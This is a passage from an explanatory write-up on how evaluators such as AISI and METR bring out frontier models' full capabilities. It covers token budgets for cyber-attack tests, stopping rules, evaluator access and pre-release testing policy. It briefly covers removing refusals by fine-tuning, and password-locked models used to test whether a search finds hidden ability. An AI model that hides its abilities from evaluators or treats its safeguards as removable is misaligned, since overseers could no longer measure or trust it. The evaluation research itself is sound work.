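Repository files are written instructions, so they count as prompting in the narrow sense, and they raised success rates little if at all. Anthropic similarly reported that it could delete most of Claude Code's system prompt without measurable loss. The instructions in a skill also count as prompting, but any scripts that come with it are tools. SkillsBench doesn't separate the two, so it is unclear how much of the 16.6-point gain came from the instructions. The gain probably came from the procedures and facts that the skills supplied, and rewording alone would be unlikely to match it.

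The ARC-AGI-3 gains don't count as narrow prompting. The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning that no person wrote and that users can't paste into a prompt because OpenAI hides it. Harness search is partly prompting, but *HERO* (2026) lists other things Meta-Harness can change: memory, the order of model calls, and steps in which the model checks its own work. Lee and colleagues' overall scores don't show how much each of these contributes.

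Most users already have the largest gain here, because OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex retain reasoning and compact long conversations by default. Only developers who build their own harness need to switch these features on. But someone with the relevant expertise still has to write the procedures in a good skill.

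## How evaluators look for a model's ceiling, and what more computation reveals

If a model breaks into a test network, evaluators know that it can. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or it may have been held back by an unclear prompt, a harness without the right tools, or a token limit that ended the attempt too early. Evaluators who want to declare a model safe have to argue from failures, so much of their work is ruling out these other explanations.

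### How AISI and METR search for a model's best performance

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a checklist for its elicitation experiments. Researchers first choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and check that test material hasn't leaked into the development data. They then fix glaring failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and try the prompting techniques that might help, including chain of thought. They report what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the effort. AISI also considers who might misuse the model, since some criminals lack the expertise to write good prompts or the computing power to run several agents at once.

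METR's guidelines from 2024 are more specific about when to stop. As METR describes the procedure, evaluators take these steps:

1. Fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools. Give it a command line, room to reason and a way to manage a long context. If there are several versions of the model or harness, use the best.
2. Run the model on a set of development tasks and read the failed attempts.
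3. Sort the failures by cause and work on the most important causes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no easily fixable failures remain and the other major causes have had attention. Evaluators may also stop after addressing the top five causes if new kinds of failure keep appearing.
5. Run the model on separate test tasks. Repair any easily fixable failures or count them as successes, and let the other failures stand.
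6. Declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so.

The sorting in step 3 uses three categories:

| Kind of failure | Example | What evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would work on nearly all tasks | The harness cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it, even during the final test |
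| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development tasks, then let it count |
| Trade-off: a fix for one task may harm others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and let any remaining cases count |

Refusals count as spurious because someone who stole the model could remove them with a little fine-tuning. But deciding which failures are spurious requires judgement, and METR warns that evaluators who wrongly call a failure spurious will overestimate the model's abilities. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed that the three categories behave as described.

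METR (2024) also limits the effort to what a small team could finish in about a month with a few million dollars. Each task gets a token budget worth at least twice what a person would charge for the work. Evaluators can claim that a model is below a danger threshold only if they have repeated the runs enough for the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below it. Otherwise, they treat the model as above the threshold.

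Finally, evaluators adjust the score for what later effort might add. METR doesn't prescribe a fixed margin, but it tried to measure a plausible one on 195 tasks with GPT-4, which is now obsolete. In a simple harness, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and OpenAI's later training raised this to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had a second model choose the best of eight actions at every step, which raised the score to 38%, but this last gain wasn't statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a well-trained model dramatically, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. The agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, which is very few by 2026 standards.

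### An attack that needed 30 million tokens

The Last Ones is an AISI test in which a model attacks a simulated company network through a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In one set of tests, AISI stopped most runs at 10 million tokens and let only a few continue to 100 million. If it had stopped every run at 10 million, it would not have seen any model finish the attack.

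Another AISI test, Cooling Tower, involves industrial control systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed it, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed both tests. Since the model had changed, this doesn't show that the earlier version could have passed with more effort.

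### What larger token budgets revealed

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* argued that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the argument to software, mathematics, academic questions and medicine. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in detail.

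They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five tests with the same simple harness, which compacted the context when it exceeded 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the harness stopped it if it kept giving the same one. In half the runs, the model received a score for each answer. The researchers also used earlier results from The Last Ones and a set of 71 shorter cyber tasks, bringing the total to 12 models.

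Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. However, some published software evaluations already allow more than 1 million tokens. The next table shows how much the models gained when the researchers exceeded the usual published limits, using the upper end of the range where limits vary.

| Test | Usual published limit, in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain |
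|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

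The published software scores obtained under the most generous limits were therefore close to what this harness could achieve, while the published scores in mathematics and on expert questions were often well below it. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens for all six models. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra computation improved results on Cybench, a test of attacking computer systems, but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of investigating attacks.

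AISI found that about 8% of the shorter cyber tasks (roughly six of 71) were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. Tasks that take people longer generally required more tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

The scoring was generous because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. Among the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most tests. Feedback also raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't provide such feedback.

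### The 80% time horizon

A model's 80% time horizon is like METR's time horizon, except that the model must have an 80% chance of completing tasks of that length, not 50%. It is therefore shorter. Suppose the chance of success falls with task length t along a standard logistic curve,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H₅₀)ᵇ)

where H₅₀ is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls. The chance is 80% when (t / H₅₀)ᵇ = 0.25, so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

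For the best current models, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the 80% horizon on its shorter cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. AISI says in another post that the longest task in this set takes 12 hours, so unless it has since added longer ones, the 14-hour figure is extrapolated and therefore less certain.

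The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Among models released over the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens than with the smaller budget. For example, a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget would become about 2.9 months at the larger one.

Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but McFadyen and colleagues found little relationship between release date and this gain on the other three tests. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks.

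### Why these gains don't come from wording

The study is good evidence that tests with small token budgets can miss considerable ability. It doesn't show that better wording would bring that ability out, because the researchers raised the budget without changing the prompts. The extra tokens let a model try several approaches, run programs and correct mistakes.

Comparisons of prompts can confuse the two effects when one prompt makes the model reason for longer. Let S(p, L) be the score with prompt p when the model uses L tokens. If the baseline prompt p₀ leads to L₀ tokens and the new prompt p₁ leads to L₁, then

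S(p₁, L₁) − S(p₀, L₀) = [S(p₁, L₁) − S(p₁, L₀)] + [S(p₁, L₀) − S(p₀, L₀)]

The first bracket is the gain from length, and the second is the gain from wording at equal length. In an invented example, a model scores 50% with the baseline prompt, using 2,000 tokens, and 58% with the new prompt, using 8,000. If it scores 51% with the new prompt when limited to 2,000 tokens, seven of the eight points came from length. The prompt that told o1-preview to take its time probably also helped mostly through length.

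A prompt that makes the model think for longer still helps the user, but a higher effort setting could give the same benefit. Researchers can separate the prompt's effect from that of extra thinking by comparing prompts across a range of equal computation budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends checking which finished runs would have succeeded under a lower limit. This requires no new runs, though a model that knew about the limit might have worked differently.

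Making several attempts at a task, which surveys include under prompting, did help less on newer models. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on all five tests the benefit tended to be smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The trend is tentative because the study covered only six models, but it fits the view that newer models need less outside help to recover from a bad start.

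### When to stop looking

Evaluators can't search forever, so they need a rule for stopping. A useful starting point is a graph of the best score so far against effort, with effort on a scale where each equal step multiplies it by ten. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the right-hand end of such a graph. If c is the largest token budget and y is the score in per cent, the slope is

g = (y(c) − y(c/2)) / log₁₀ 2

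The value g is the number of points that another tenfold increase in computation would add if the curve kept rising at the same rate. A curve is said to have levelled off when g is below 1.

A single run can nearly decide whether results count as level or still rising. Five runs of each of 71 cyber tasks make 355 runs, so one extra success between half the budget and the full budget adds 0.28 points. That makes g about 0.9, which counts as level, while two extra successes make it 1.9, which counts as still rising. Evaluators should therefore calculate a confidence interval for g and require its upper end to be below their limit before counting the results as level.

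Even a precisely measured plateau is weak evidence of a ceiling, because it shows only that more of the same effort doesn't help. In the AISI study, at least 92% of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating an answer, not because it ran out of tokens, so a larger budget couldn't have helped them. HealthBench scores stayed flat as single runs grew longer, but splitting the budget into ten runs raised the share of conversations with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%.

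A model's training can also cause a plateau. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. At that limit, the trained model scored 42.4 points higher than the original, but with 64,000 tokens it scored 24.6 points lower because it rarely used the extra space. An evaluator who tested only the trained model would have mistaken a habit of giving short answers for a limit on ability. The harness can have a similar effect, as the two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

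A better rule combines the graph with METR's procedure:

1. Before testing, choose the score that would call for extra safeguards and decide whose resources the test should represent. If the model reaches that score, stop, because the exact ceiling no longer matters for the decision.
2. Raise the token budget until the upper end of the interval for g falls below a limit chosen in advance.
3. Fix spurious failures, then change something other than the budget, such as the harness, the prompt or the model's fine-tuning. Repeat step 2 after each change.
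4. Stop when several different kinds of change in a row, including some by a second team, have added less than a chosen amount on held-out tasks.
5. Report the best score with the effort behind it, and add a margin for what a determined user might still find.

The number of changes tried in step 4 matters. If each new method has a 10% chance of producing a large improvement, five in a row will all fail 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). It would take 29 methods to bring the chance that all of them fail below 5%. METR's limit of five major causes may be sensible for a month's work, but it can't establish that the search is complete.

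The effort axis needs the same units for every model. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) explains that the choice to count or ignore cached tokens, which the model rereads at each step, moves the curve sideways without changing its shape. Many published scores can't be placed on such a graph. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources and found that 69% didn't give a token limit.

Evaluators can test the rule on a password-locked model to see how far below the model's full ability the search stops, as METR suggests for its own procedure.

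### What limited time and access hide

Outside evaluators often have to stop long before a model's performance plateaus. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build a harness for the model or repeat failed runs. When METR tested o1 in 2024, small changes to the harness brought substantial gains, but METR couldn't fix the spurious failures in the roughly ten days it had, so it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

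The kind of access determines which methods evaluators can try:

| Access | What evaluators can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Write prompts, read outputs and sometimes chains of thought, and perhaps test a version that doesn't refuse |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities it gives to tokens |
| White-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal activations, and control how fine-tuning works |

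Evaluators with only black-box access depend mainly on prompts, tools and repeated attempts, so they will miss an ability that appears only after fine-tuning, however good their prompts are. Access to token probabilities can partly compensate for limited time, because it gives more precise estimates from fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues argue that time and access generally can't replace each other, since deeper access takes longer to use.

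Developers have reason to limit access because evaluators could leak trade secrets or methods for getting around safeguards, and a long evaluation may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think supervised access, confidentiality agreements and similar precautions could keep these risks manageable. They recommend black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large jumps in capability, and white-box access when a decision to release the model depends on the result.

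### Rules that rest on testing before release

Many companies' safety policies and some laws rely on tests that developers run before releasing a model. These tests work best if the model's abilities stay roughly the same after release. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) questions whether they do, because of what it calls non-model gains, improvements that don't come from a better underlying model. Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs. Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, harnesses and specialised fine-tuning. Asset gain comes from restricted resources that the developer doesn't have, such as a government's list of undisclosed software flaws.

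These gains can overturn a test result even if the model hasn't changed. A model that a developer found safe with 2.5 million tokens may prove unsafe when a user runs it with 50 million. A harness published six months after the model's release can quickly spread to all its users, and falling prices let more people afford larger token budgets.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than what the model can do. Evaluators can answer this by testing up to a realistic budget, without finding an absolute ceiling. Developers would also watch for new harnesses and techniques after release and retest their models when something important appears. Forecasting may help with gains from more inference computation, since performance often follows a fairly regular curve, but gains from new harnesses are harder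 to forecast.

They also want rules to cover more than the companies that train models. Someone who builds a much more capable agent on top of a model might have to test that agent, and cloud companies might look for suspicious patterns of heavy computation. They acknowledge that this monitoring faces serious legal, technical and privacy problems. Most of the paper's contributors work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if other companies took on some of the responsibility for safety.

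One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any harness or budget can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing before release remains necessary, but argue that cheaper ways to bring out existing abilities would still let more people use them. The strongest evidence is for inference gain, from AISI's study. The evidence for systems gain is more mixed, because replacing one competent harness with another often makes little difference. Nobody has measured asset gain well.

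Retesting after release helps only if the developer can still act on the result. A developer can restrict access or add safeguards to a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Evaluators therefore need a larger safety margin before a model's weights are released, because the developer can't undo the release if they have underestimated the model.
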